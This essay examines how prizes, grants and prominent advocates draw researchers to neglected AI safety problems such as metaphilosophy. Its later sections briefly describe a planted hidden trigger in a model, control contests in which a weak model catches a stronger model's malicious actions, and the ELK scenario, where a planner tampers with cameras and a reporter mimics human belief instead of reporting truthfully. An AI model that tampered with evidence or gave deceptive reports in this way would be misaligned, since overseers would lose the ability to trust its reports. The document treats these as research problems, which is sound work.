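# How prizes, grants and prominent people draw researchers to neglected problems in AI safety

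## What a neglected problem is, and the ways to draw people to it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. Much of the technical research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. More than a hundred people in the field study how neural networks work on the inside, while some other questions have a handful of researchers or none. Someone who thinks one of those neglected questions matters can offer a prize for work on it, fund research through grants, or get a well-known person to speak up for it.

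Wei Dai asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) which of these ways to draw people to metaphilosophy he should try, if any. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works, or ought to work. The research organisation Forethought describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency who has long contributed to AI safety. He took up metaphilosophy at about 35, after earlier interests in probability and decision theory (the theory of what makes a choice rational). At 45 he wrote that he was not making much progress by himself.

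His practical reason for caring is that people may come to rely on AI systems to answer philosophical questions, including questions about what is worth wanting. He wrote in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would likely waste most of what the future could offer. In the discussion under the 2023 post, he listed some ways this could happen. Training models on human ratings of their answers may favour arguments that look good to the rater over arguments that are good. Many people cannot recognise good philosophy, so they might not know how to get it from a model capable of it. A company might also discover that its model is bad at philosophy only after building it, and then be unwilling to tell its investors.

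Dai named two ways to recruit attention and resources. He could draw on his fame from cryptocurrency, or he could start a prize or grant programme with his own money. He was inclined to do neither, and gave five reasons:

- inertia;
- unfamiliarity;
- uncertainty about getting any return;
- fear of too much attention from people who lack "the highest caliber of thinking";
- fear of signalling the wrong thing, because he would have to promote an idea with his own money when it ought to attract attention on its merits.

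He added that good arguments could change his mind. Inertia and unfamiliarity are particular to him, and a hired organiser could deal with much of both. The uncertain return, the unwanted attention and the bad signal would trouble almost anyone who funds an obscure topic. These three concerns are also claims about how other people behave, so past prizes and grants are evidence about them. One of those prizes, a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, offered money for work on nearly the same topic as Dai's.

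### Counting the people

A problem is neglected when it gets far less work than its importance would justify. We can measure the amount of work, at least roughly. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) listed the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents, counting two half-time researchers as one. He counted about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. He estimates that the technical staff grew by 21% a year and the non-technical staff by about 30%.

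McAleese assigns each technical organisation to a single topic. The following distribution adds up his figures for the organisations active in 2025.

| Topic | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly empirical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability (how networks work inside) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
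| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary work | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of ideal agents) | 8 | 1% |
| Seven further topics together | 20 | 3% |

The 17 topics don't include the philosophical competence of AI systems. Agent foundations is probably the closest, since it includes the decision theory that Dai worked on earlier, and its eight people work at three organisations. It was a larger topic until 2024, when, according to McAleese's list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its ten-person technical effort. The topic lost more than half of its people because one organisation changed direction, which is very unlikely to happen to interpretability.

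These figures are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Because he gives each organisation one label, all 40 people he counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability, whatever they work on. Several readers thought the total too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where McAleese had 30. Another noticed that his figures for past years had all risen since his earlier count, and inferred that the present total might be short by 50 to 100%. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on a second forum believed that it left out dozens of organisations. *Safety Research & Resources*, part of an EA Crux Project wiki that compiles figures from other sources, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates "several thousand people" when it includes researchers at major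 companies and universities. Many of the missing people work at large companies, so a fuller count would probably add more to the big rows of the table than to the small ones. But the count would also miss academics who give part of their time to an obscure topic, and eight more people would double the number working on a topic that has eight.

The funding figures are less reliable. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts total philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, a figure taken from a separate funding overview. It also estimates that one career change into AI safety costs $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the training programme. If that range is about right, a private donor of ordinary wealth could pay for a few people to switch, which would be a large change for a topic with eight researchers.

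### Who says that it matters

A neglected problem must also be important, which can't be established by counting. Calling a problem neglected is therefore a judgement, and people who know the problem well may reject it. As evidence for the lack of work, Dai cited the fact that nobody had mentioned the subject in any of the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find. He had to argue for its importance, and people responded to that argument very differently in the replies to his post.

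Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote the longest sceptical reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He has a deep interest in the topic, but he objected that the concept is so broad that a person reaches it by thinking hard enough about anything, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. He was not sure that people who use the word mean anything coherent by it. He suggested that perhaps there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and humans make it up from their upbringing and surroundings.

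Dai agreed this was possible, said he had considered the idea himself, and wished more people would study it. Another commenter thought Leahy's doubt made the work more urgent, because if there is no right philosophical method for an AI system to discover, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand decisions to systems smarter than they are. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position", but thought buying time through regulation had to come first.

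Other commenters accepted the questions but disliked the label. One preferred to start from a mathematical theory of agents and then model agents that reason about philosophy, partly because "philosophy" may not be a natural category. Another would start with a set of interesting questions and look for a category later. A third suspected that many people in AI safety who thought about the same matter would call it metacognition or concept formation. How many people work on a problem, and so whether it is neglected, depends partly on how one defines it. A researcher on the theory of agents, for example, might be doing part of what Dai wants.

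### Why a problem stays neglected

Dai described four people in AI safety he had discussed the subject with, mostly in private. Person A expects that the first highly capable AI, if it is aligned, will soon make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and that these copies can then deal with the philosophy. Person B thinks philosophical competence will be easy to build and has an idea for how to do it, but is too busy to write it up. Person C keeps the subject in the back of their mind while working on other things. Person D considers it important and too neglected, but believes their own talents lie in alignment.

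So even among people who had heard the argument from its main proponent, two saw no great need for work on it now, and two took it seriously but worked on something else. A small grant might have given Person B the weeks needed to write up the idea. A prize seems less likely to influence Person D, who has already compared the two topics and chosen.

Urgency explains part of this. Leahy expected humanity to die unless it made very rapid progress on government regulation and practical safety, and he considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent. Anyone who, like him, expects very powerful AI within a few years will find it hard to spend those years on a question with no visible end.

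Difficulty explains another part of the neglect. Leahy thought it extremely hard to reach anything tangible by reasoning about such topics, and he worried that clever young people would stay absorbed in them until their funding ran out. Dai's own ten years are some evidence of that difficulty, as he more or less admits, but he was working alone, so they cannot show what ten people would have managed.

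Career concerns can also deter people from working on a neglected problem. Leahy wrote that the subject has no good institutions, norms, groups or funding, and that people who push a strange idea lose credibility they could have used to promote more practical proposals. A commenter with a graduate education in philosophy wrote that perhaps a few hundred people a year follow the same chain of questions as Dai did and become graduate students in philosophy. According to the commenter, they eventually decide that they will never answer all the questions, and settle for good publications in some sub-field. The commenter had also noticed pressure on the job market to defend one's own theory dogmatically in order to seem impressive. Established researchers in other fields also lose time, skill and standing when they move to a new topic.

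One reply argued that the puzzle is smaller than Dai made it, because most framings that one person proposes without institutional backing get little uptake. The silence around this one may therefore need no special explanation. That seems right, though incomplete. It also gives funders some reason for hope, since money can buy institutional backing.

### Problems that are hard to see

The remaining cause of neglect is that people do not see the problem, or do not understand it when they do. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or understandable. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. He says legibility is really a spectrum, but uses two classes for simplicity. He adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to overlook a problem that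 leaders cannot see, so it goes without work. The terms apply equally well to other outsiders, for whom a legible problem is one whose importance and content they can readily see.

When readers asked for examples, Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which describes the philosophical competence of AI systems as "largely still illegible and hence neglected". The version on a second forum shows other entries, including the chance that AI systems will concentrate resources and power by coordinating very well with each other, and the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good. The last entry is the problem of illegible problems itself. After writing the list, Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about making every problem on it clear to the people who matter.

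Dai concludes from this distinction that work on legible problems can do net harm. If leaders hold back a new AI system only because of the problems they can see, researchers who solve those problems bring the release forward and leave less time for the problems that nobody sees. On this reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai would like more philosophers to take up the philosophical problems in AI safety, but told one correspondent that their best contribution is probably to explain these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because the problems are so hard to solve directly.

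Commenters objected to two of Dai's points. One commenter doubted that leaders hold back AI development over safety problems, since it continues even though unsolved alignment problems are plain to see. About a week after Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders behave like this, Dai's ranking of legible and illegible work loses its main support, but his simpler claim that people do not work on problems they cannot see still holds.

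The same commenter's other doubt is a stronger objection to intervening at all. Legibility may go together with importance, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce talent from urgent problems to fruitless ones. The commenter was glad to see people publish lists of neglected problems but suspected that many entries "will have been neglected for good reason". Leahy has a similar suspicion about metaphilosophy. A confused problem and a deep one can look the same to an outsider, and Dai offers no test for telling them apart. McAleese's figures show large numbers of people working on interpretability and evaluations, where a researcher can run an experiment and show the result. The figures fit Dai's view that visibility attracts work and the view that people go where they can make progress equally well.

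Another reader pointed out that problems become legible gradually, and that working directly on a partly legible problem may be a good way to make it more legible.

### Publishing progress first

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* gave Dai similar advice and wondered whether more people would join him if he had more concrete progress to show. In the commenter's view, someone who wants to start a field has to build it, and the best way is to show that its problems are tractable as well as interesting. The commenter compared three efforts. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky built a community around the study of rationality with a long series of essays, some fiction and spin-off organisations, but it has produced few research results. MIRI and those who followed it into theoretical alignment published papers slowly but steadily, but most were never peer reviewed, so people who wanted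 academic recognition tended to stay away. Alignment researchers at the large AI companies have good salaries, journal and conference publications, and products that use their work.

Dai had done none of this for metaphilosophy. The commenter thought he would have at least a small following by now if he had published regular progress reports between the ages of 35 and 45.

The advice addresses two of Dai's fears, because published work draws attention on its merits and hard technical writing tends to put off readers who cannot follow it. But it would require more output from Dai, who has just said that he is stuck. Another reader, who liked Dai's writing and wanted more of it, doubted that drawing attention would achieve much, since very few people are both qualified and interested. That reader suggested explaining decision theory and related ideas to a wider audience, so that more people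 get far enough to care. Someone else recommended hiring an event organiser and holding regular retreats to find a few clear thinkers and form a research group, and reported great success with a similar approach. Leahy suggested founding a company or institution, because he believes that philosophy improves through contact with hard practical tasks. Dai asked him which philosophical questions that would clear up.

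### Push and pull funding

Money can bring in people other than the proponent, through either push or pull funding. Push funding, such as a grant or a salary, pays before anyone has done the work. Pull funding, such as a prize, pays after the work is complete and someone has judged it. Oscar Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* that pull funding is appealing for AI safety because the funder pays only for work that turned out to be valuable. He adds in a note that the winner might have done the work without the prize. A funder of a neglected problem is trying to buy additional work, meaning work that would not have happened without the money.

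Grants put the financial risk on the funder, while prizes put it on the researchers. A grant-maker has to choose people in advance, when applicants know things about their own ability that they cannot easily prove, and loses the money if the project fails. A prize-giver avoids that choice, but researchers must support themselves without knowing whether they will win, and some are too poor or too cautious to do so. Delaney suggests combining grants (push funding) with prizes (pull funding) to help with this.

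Prizes and grants also require the funder to know different things. To award a prize well, someone must be able to recognise good work when it is submitted. Delaney notes that checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, but that in loosely defined policy work, judging whether an idea is good is harder than having it. Metaphilosophy looks more like the policy case. By Dai's own account, people are poor at recognising good philosophy, and that would include the judges of a metaphilosophy prize. A grant-maker needs to know less, because it is enough to believe that a particular researcher is worth a year's salary. But in a field with almost nobody in it, there is little track record to base that belief on.

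Dai's fame fits neither form. Using it would cost him no prize money, and it might reach people who have never read an AI safety forum. But it would not pay anyone to do the research, and it would attract the broad, unselected audience he feared.

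## How a prize buys work: money, odds and prestige

Because a prize pays only after the work is done, someone deciding whether to enter has to compare what the entry will probably bring with what it will cost. In rough terms, entering makes sense if

pV + R + I > C

Here p is the chance of winning, V is the size of the prize, R is the value of any reputation gained, I is how much the entrant cares about the work itself, and C is the cost of the time. A 1-in-40 chance of winning $5,000 is worth $125 on average, which pays for two and a half hours of work by someone who values their time at $50 an hour. Anyone who spends a week on an entry must believe their odds are much better or want something besides the money. Entrants can also benefit without winning, since a published essay can still find readers.

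### The contest model

The chance of winning depends on how hard everyone else works. The standard economic model assumes n equally able entrants who care only about money, and gives each a chance of winning equal to their share of all the work done. If one entrant does work worth x and the rivals together do work worth Y, the entrant's expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x

The entrant should keep going until one more dollar's worth of work raises the expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the entrants are all alike, Y equals (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives the work each entrant does, and multiplying by n gives the total:

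- each entrant spends (n − 1)V/n²;
- all entrants together spend (n − 1)V/n.

Two people competing for $10,000 would each do $2,500 worth of work, or $5,000 in total. Ten people would each do $900 worth, or $9,000 in total. More entrants therefore produce more work in total but less each, and the total never quite reaches the value of the prize. Each entrant's expected profit is the prize divided by the square of the number of entrants, so it falls from $2,500 with two entrants to $100 with ten.

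The model assumes that extra work reliably improves an entrant's odds, which isn't true if the judges are poor at telling good entries from bad ones. If each entrant's chance depended on the square root of their work instead of the work itself, everyone would do half as much work. A metaphilosophy prize would be especially likely to have this problem because its entries are so hard to judge.

Unequal ability matters even more. Suppose two equally good professionals are competing and together do work worth half the prize. A newcomer who adds a dollar's worth of work of the same quality gains a chance of winning worth about two dollars. If that work takes the newcomer twice as long as it would take a professional, the gain only covers the cost, so there is no financial reason to enter. With ten professionals in the contest, even a newcomer who is only about 11% slower has no financial reason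 to enter.

Sponsors rarely use such models. A reader commenting on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, the forum version of a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, listed 16 papers on contests, mostly theoretical, that the review had left out. The reviewers replied that the theory seemed too far removed from how large prizes work in practice, and the reader responded that those prizes might be badly designed.

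### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two contributors to the forum LessWrong, ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to January 2019 with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) initially offered $5,000 in total for new ideas about aligning the goals of smarter-than-human AI with humanity's. Technical, philosophical and strategic work all qualified. Entries could be any length but had to appear online for the first time during the round. Christiano made the final decision, which the organisers described as subjective.

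The first round went better than the organisers had hoped. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported more than 40 entries and tripled the payout to $15,000. The table below shows all four rounds. Its last column applies the contest formula to the sum the organisers had promised in advance, treating it as a single prize.

| Round | Entries | Promised | Paid | Prizes | Paid per entry | Work per entrant in the model |
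|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Nov–Dec 2017) | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 | about $375 | $122 |
| 2 (Jan–Apr 2018) | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 | $263 |
| 3 (Apr–Jun 2018) | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 | $764 |
| 4 (Jul–Dec 2018) | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 | $900 |

The payments add up to $60,000. LessWrong's page about the prize gives the total as $50,000, but the four amounts it lists also sum to $60,000 and match the individual prizes in the organisers' announcements.

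Between the first and last rounds, the money paid per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. The contrast is sharper for the promised sums, which rose from about $125 per entry to $1,000. These are the sums that matter for motive in the first round, because entrants didn't know that the organisers would triple the payout. In the model, a first-round entrant could expect a profit of only about $3, so most of the people who submitted those 40 entries must have had some other motive or badly overestimated their chances.

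The counts are not strictly comparable. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants, some of whom submitted several pieces, so some of the apparent drop from 37 to 12 may come from counting people instead of entries. They limited each person to one entry in the fourth round and, suspecting that two and a half months had been too short, kept it open for more than five. It drew ten entries, whereas the first round had drawn 40 in two months.

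### Why participation fell

When the organisers closed the prize in January 2019, they and the participants discussed what had gone wrong. One organiser thought the early rounds had attracted people because the prize was new. The new prize may simply have given researchers a reason to finish old drafts, which would have left fewer to submit in later rounds. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the first round with a taxonomy of the ways in which optimising for a proxy can fail to achieve the real goal, and he said that 20% of the piece had been sitting in his drafts folder for months.

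A participant suggested instead that perhaps 30 people who would not otherwise have attempted alignment research tried it early on, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up. The participant had felt this way in the second round. Another person said entering had come to seem pointless because most of the winners were established people who would have done their work anyway.

The list of winners gives some support to this. Garrabrant, his MIRI colleague Vanessa Kosoy, and Alexander Turner won eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 (including one that Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski). One commenter could not find any winner who had a full-time project other than alignment. Turner replied that he had developed his third-round entry in his spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week, while doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework. So an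 outsider could win, although Turner was a committed one.

The problem was already visible in the comments on the first announcement. A reader asked what chance they would have of contributing anything useful if professional safety researchers were also entering. One of those professionals wondered whether to hold back and let others join. Mowshowitz and Slepnev told him to enter, which makes sense if the aim is to get the best work but not if it is to recruit newcomers.

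Low rewards were the third explanation. An organiser wrote that nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but hard to offer unless one already has some. Winning did bring a little prestige. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed several first-round winners among its research updates, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) announced that its former intern Turner had won. But these were the winners' own institutions, or close to them, and already knew about the work.

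The organiser also thought that a fall in entries could make a prize less prestigious, which would reduce entries further. A commenter expected instead that fewer entries would improve the odds and attract people until the numbers settled at some positive level. The contest model supports the commenter, but over these four rounds better odds weren't enough to reverse the decline. The prize ended at ten entries, so it is impossible to know whether the numbers would have settled there. The commenter thought that larger sums were still worth trying, but the organiser feared that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

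We think a poor financial return may explain why the prize stayed small, but not why participation fell, since the return was improving. Fading novelty and discouragement could each explain the decline. Participation dropped sharply after the second round, by which time Garrabrant and Kosoy had each won twice. This slightly favours discouragement, but it is weak evidence because the counting method changed at the same point.

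The prize also closed because its organisers ran out of energy. The organiser who proposed ending it said that a project that wasn't growing was no fun to work on, and that he had no good ideas for getting it to grow again. He still considered it a good use of money and thought the main drawback was the time it took. In the first round, he and Mowshowitz had judged the entries and sent feedback to entrants. One organiser promised to write up the lessons, and readers were still asking for that post months later.

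### What entrants said about their motives

Several entrants said the prize had changed what they did. Garrabrant thought he would probably not have finished his taxonomy without it, and that writing the taxonomy got him started on the public posts that followed. Kosoy won the third round with an essay explaining her research agenda, which the organisers found much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. She later said that without the prize she would probably not have written it, or only much later. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but the prize seemed to welcome a piece without them. Looking back, she thought the essay would have been worth her time even with no prize.

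In Kosoy's case, then, the prize seems to have worked mainly by making a type of writing respectable. Another reader reacted to the first results by starting to put real effort into alignment. The reader was confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that it was the prize's message that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, also said that recognition mattered more to him than money.

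Other people reported no effect. One had considered writing more to compete for the money, but did no extra work. Another, who worked full-time on LessWrong, did not enter because he thought a winning entry would take him about a month. These reports are few and come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common either reaction was.

Everitt's prize caused a dispute about what the organisers were trying to buy. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Everitt and Marcus Hutter $5,000 for a detailed paper on possible sources of misalignment. A commenter pointed out that the paper was 67 pages long and already under way, and saw no point in rewarding it if the goal was to encourage work that would not otherwise have happened.

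Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work reliably have plenty of money. Restricting the prize to additional work would save him some money but push every winner to make it look as though the prize had caused their work. Someone else argued that a prize meant to raise the prestige of a field only needs people to trust that it rewards useful work. The critic didn't want a formal rule either, since entrants would learn to game it. We find Christiano's reply convincing for a funder who wants to support a whole field over many years. It is less helpful to someone like Dai, who would be spending his own money to get a particular topic started. Dai won $2,500 in the fourth round for two posts on problems in AI safety.

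### Proposed redesigns

Participants suggested several ways to run a better prize, including committing in advance to award it for a long time. The person who proposed this assumed that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. A new prize would go to them at first, which would look like a waste because they would have done the work anyway. But other capable people would eventually notice that the income was dependable, and would put in the months needed to compete. The proposer thought this might take more than a year, and admitted that it would require a lot of money and trust. The AI Alignment Prize didn't test the idea, because its organisers never promised more than one round ahead.

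Another proposal was to split the prize in two. The first part would resemble well-known prizes in other fields and aim to raise the prestige of alignment research. The second would support people without funding. It would have no rounds and would pay for any submission or nomination that met a quality standard, deducting any salary or grant the author had already received for the work. The proposer hoped that a productive researcher could live on these payments alone if the prize had enough money.

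Paying for everything above a threshold removes much of the discouragement in the contest model, because an entrant's chance no longer depends on how many professionals have entered. But the funder can't know the total cost in advance. The proposer would adjust the threshold according to the budget and the quality of submissions, which controls the cost but brings back some of the competition. Since the standard would be subjective, researchers would have to trust the judges before giving up months of paid work.

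The organiser who had suggested closing the prize concluded from the discussion that money was better spent on getting more people started, and that beginners need gradual rewards more than a single high-stakes competition. He suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others warned that experienced researchers with time to mentor were already doing so, in which case paying them more would produce few new mentors.

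### English agricultural prizes

Like most prizes, the AI Alignment Prize had no comparison group. The Rethink Priorities review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation. That study covers farm machinery in England between 1839 and 1939.

For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held a competition at its annual show. The Society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward and how large the prizes would be. Its engineers then tested the entries, for example by running reaping machines on a working farm during the harvest. Over a century, inventors submitted 15,032 entries and the Society made 1,986 awards, worth more than £1 million in today's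 money.

The Society might have offered prizes in areas where inventors were already busy and would have produced more patents anyway, so a simple comparison of prizes and patents would be misleading. Brunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the years from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then machines for growing and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops and cattle feed. The Society had set the order in 1855, so the timing of the prizes could not respond to the latest inventions.

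During the rotation years, the prizes were still associated with more entries and patents, and the effects of money and gold medals were even larger than in the full period. Inventors who entered the competitions patented most in the year of the show, about a year after the Society announced the prizes. The gold medal had the largest effect on entries, although the Society announced only 16 and awarded 13. The cash prize covered, on average, about a third of the sale price of one machine, so nobody could have recovered their development costs from it. But a medal showed farmers that the Society's engineers had approved the machine, which made it powerful advertising.

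The prizes probably drew some inventors away from other kinds of machine, but this seems to explain only part of the increase in patents. Brunt and colleagues found that people who invented repeatedly were not significantly more likely to switch categories when the Society announced a prize in a new one. Patents in the chosen categories also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, possibly because the prizes showed everyone which problems were important. The 2011 working paper concludes that redirected activity cannot explain the increase. *Inducement prizes and innovation*, the published version (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), concludes more cautiously that redirection can "only be partly" the explanation.

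Proper judging was expensive. The trials cost the Society about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and the tractor trials of 1920 alone cost almost £5,000. The expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions.

Kudymowa and colleagues report that in one version of the analysis, an extra medal was associated with an 8% increase in patents. They trust the direction of this effect, but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply well to modern prizes. We share that doubt, particularly for philosophical research, because an essay on metaphilosophy has no customers, unlike a prize-winning plough that could be sold to thousands of farmers. But the effect on inventors who never entered is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw attention to a neglected problem.

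### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more sceptical. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) studies the Royal Society of Arts, which offered medals and cash for inventions from the 1750s. Some economists cite the Society as proof that prizes work. Khan matched several thousand of its prizes with patent records and biographical information about the applicants. The Society originally refused to reward patented inventions. According to Kudymowa and colleagues' summary of her findings, inventors with commercially valuable ideas therefore took out patents, and the Society was left with the rest. It eventually called its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for a stronger patent system.

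Her earlier work points to problems with judging. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, Khan (2014) found that 19th-century prizewinners tended to come from more privileged classes than patent holders. The awards were largely unpredictable and unrelated to measures such as an invention's commercial success. In the contest model, unpredictable judging reduces entrants' effort, because working harder no longer improves their odds of winning. Khan also found that the institutions she surveyed never awarded most of the prizes they offered.

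The most famous example is the Longitude Prize, £20,000 that the British government offered in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but according to Brunt and colleagues he had to wait until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a guide from an organisation that runs such competitions, still presents the prize as a model that spurred critical advances in navigation. Both accounts can be true, since a prize may attract the right person even if its organisers then treat him badly.

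Khan mainly recommends relying on markets wherever they work. Kudymowa and colleagues respond that this doesn't count against prizes where no adequate market exists, as with medicines for neglected tropical diseases, and Khan accepts this exception. Questions like Dai's clearly fall under the exception. Nobody can patent an answer to them, so the best entrants won't pass up a prize to seek a patent instead. They might pass it up for well-paid jobs, but the AI Alignment Prize had the opposite problem, with too many established researchers among its winners. Khan's evidence about arbitrary judging seems more worrying to us for such a prize.

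### Money, medals and the number of winners

The wider evidence on how to design a prize is thin. Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed six studies that bear on cash and prestige. The results were mixed, but overall, larger cash rewards were only weakly associated with innovation, and medals appeared to be a stronger incentive. They recommend offering money only to the extent that it makes a prize more prestigious and visible. This may be hard to do because prestige also costs money. They quote an estimate by Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, that running a $50,000 prize properly might cost $500,000 or more, including publicity and administration.

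Entrants to large prizes often spend more than the prize is worth, which the contest model rules out for people who care only about the money. The Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight offered $10 million and drew at least $100 million in private investment. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that large prizes typically attract two to ten times their cash value in investment, though they had not checked the figures and suspect that researchers mostly study the successful cases. The extra money comes from companies and wealthy people who want publicity or hope to sell the technology later. Someone funding a prize for an obscure theoretical question can't count on either motive to bring in extra money.

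Their review also covers how many people should win. In a field experiment with 184 participants in a software contest, giving all the money to one winner led to more novel entries than dividing it. An online experiment and an analysis of 260 contests on an innovation platform gave the same result for single contests. But when contests followed one another, people who had won nothing in the first put less effort into the next. This fits the discouragement that participants in the AI Alignment Prize described. That prize had several winners in every round, but at least 34 of the first 40 entries won nothing.

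Another study in the review, of about 10,000 software competitions, found that people tried harder when there were fewer competitors, as in the contest model. But having more competitors made an exceptionally good solution more likely, and it gave better results overall on problems where nobody knew which approach would work. A separate analysis of 166 scientific challenges found that people from distant fields were more likely to succeed. Both findings are a reason to open a prize on a neglected problem to outsiders, provided the organisers are able to read the entries.

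The sponsor also has to decide what ends the contest. A commenter on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* distinguished prizes with a fixed deadline from prizes with a fixed objective. With a deadline, as in the AI Alignment Prize, the sponsor can leave the goal vague and reward the best entries, but may find that none is good enough. The Royal Agricultural Society had this problem in 1877, when it withheld a gold medal because no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough. It awarded the medal to an improved machine a year later. A prize for the first person to reach an objective can stay open for decades without paying for inadequate work, but the sponsor must be able to state exactly what would count as success.

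## Prizes for solving a stated problem

The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost any new idea about alignment. A sponsor can instead name one problem and pay for progress on it, so entrants know what to work on and judges have a standard. Delaney, writing in July 2026, says this works well when solutions are easy to check and the winner is hard to predict, since otherwise the sponsor could fund that person in advance. The sponsor should also want publicity and be able to get it, which makes sensitive subjects a poor fit. His example is DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose autonomous vehicle challenges brought varied talent into the field.

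Some AI safety problems meet these standards much better than others. Delaney's best candidate is hardware for verifying how people use computing power. A sponsor could, for example, ask for a device that restricts a data centre to running existing AI models, and specify its cost and quality in detail. He places AI control in the middle. Entrants in a control contest might have to use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability.

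Some interpretability problems also have answers that are easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a hidden trigger in a model and offered $50,000 for working out what it was. They could check entries against the trigger they had planted. But Delaney warns that the field may change direction within a year, making a prize for one approach much less relevant. He is also pessimistic about specifying in technical detail what a solution to alignment would look like, so a panel would have to judge even the billion-dollar alignment prize he mentions.

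### Meeting the target without solving the problem

Entrants may exploit a badly stated target. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23 asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) points out that an entrant could easily cheat by writing simple true-or-false questions and marking the wrong answers as correct. Larger models get more facts right, so they would almost certainly score worse. The entry would meet the stated target but reveal nothing about language models.

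The organisers therefore hired people to answer at least 50 random examples from each winning task. Their answers matched the entrants' labels 98 to 100% of the time. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by choosing examples that only one publicly available family of models got wrong.

A panel of experts can reject an entry that follows the rules but misses the point. But this takes more of the judges' time, and Delaney notes that entrants may then try to impress the panel. He also worries that any large prize discourages people from sharing early results, so several teams waste effort on the same intermediate steps. He proposes paying for partial results and promising failures if the winners publish them.

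### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, who had funded the AI Alignment Prize, later founded the Alignment Research Center. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had introduced the problem a month earlier. The paper describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planning algorithm that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras.

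Suppose the system is guarding a diamond. If the model can predict what a tampered camera will show, information about the tampering is probably somewhere in its internal calculations. To extract it, the developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only check its answers in situations that humans understand, and two very different reporters would pass that test:

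- a direct translator, which reports what the model has worked out about the world;
- a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

These reporters' answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when a truthful answer matters most. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the translator.

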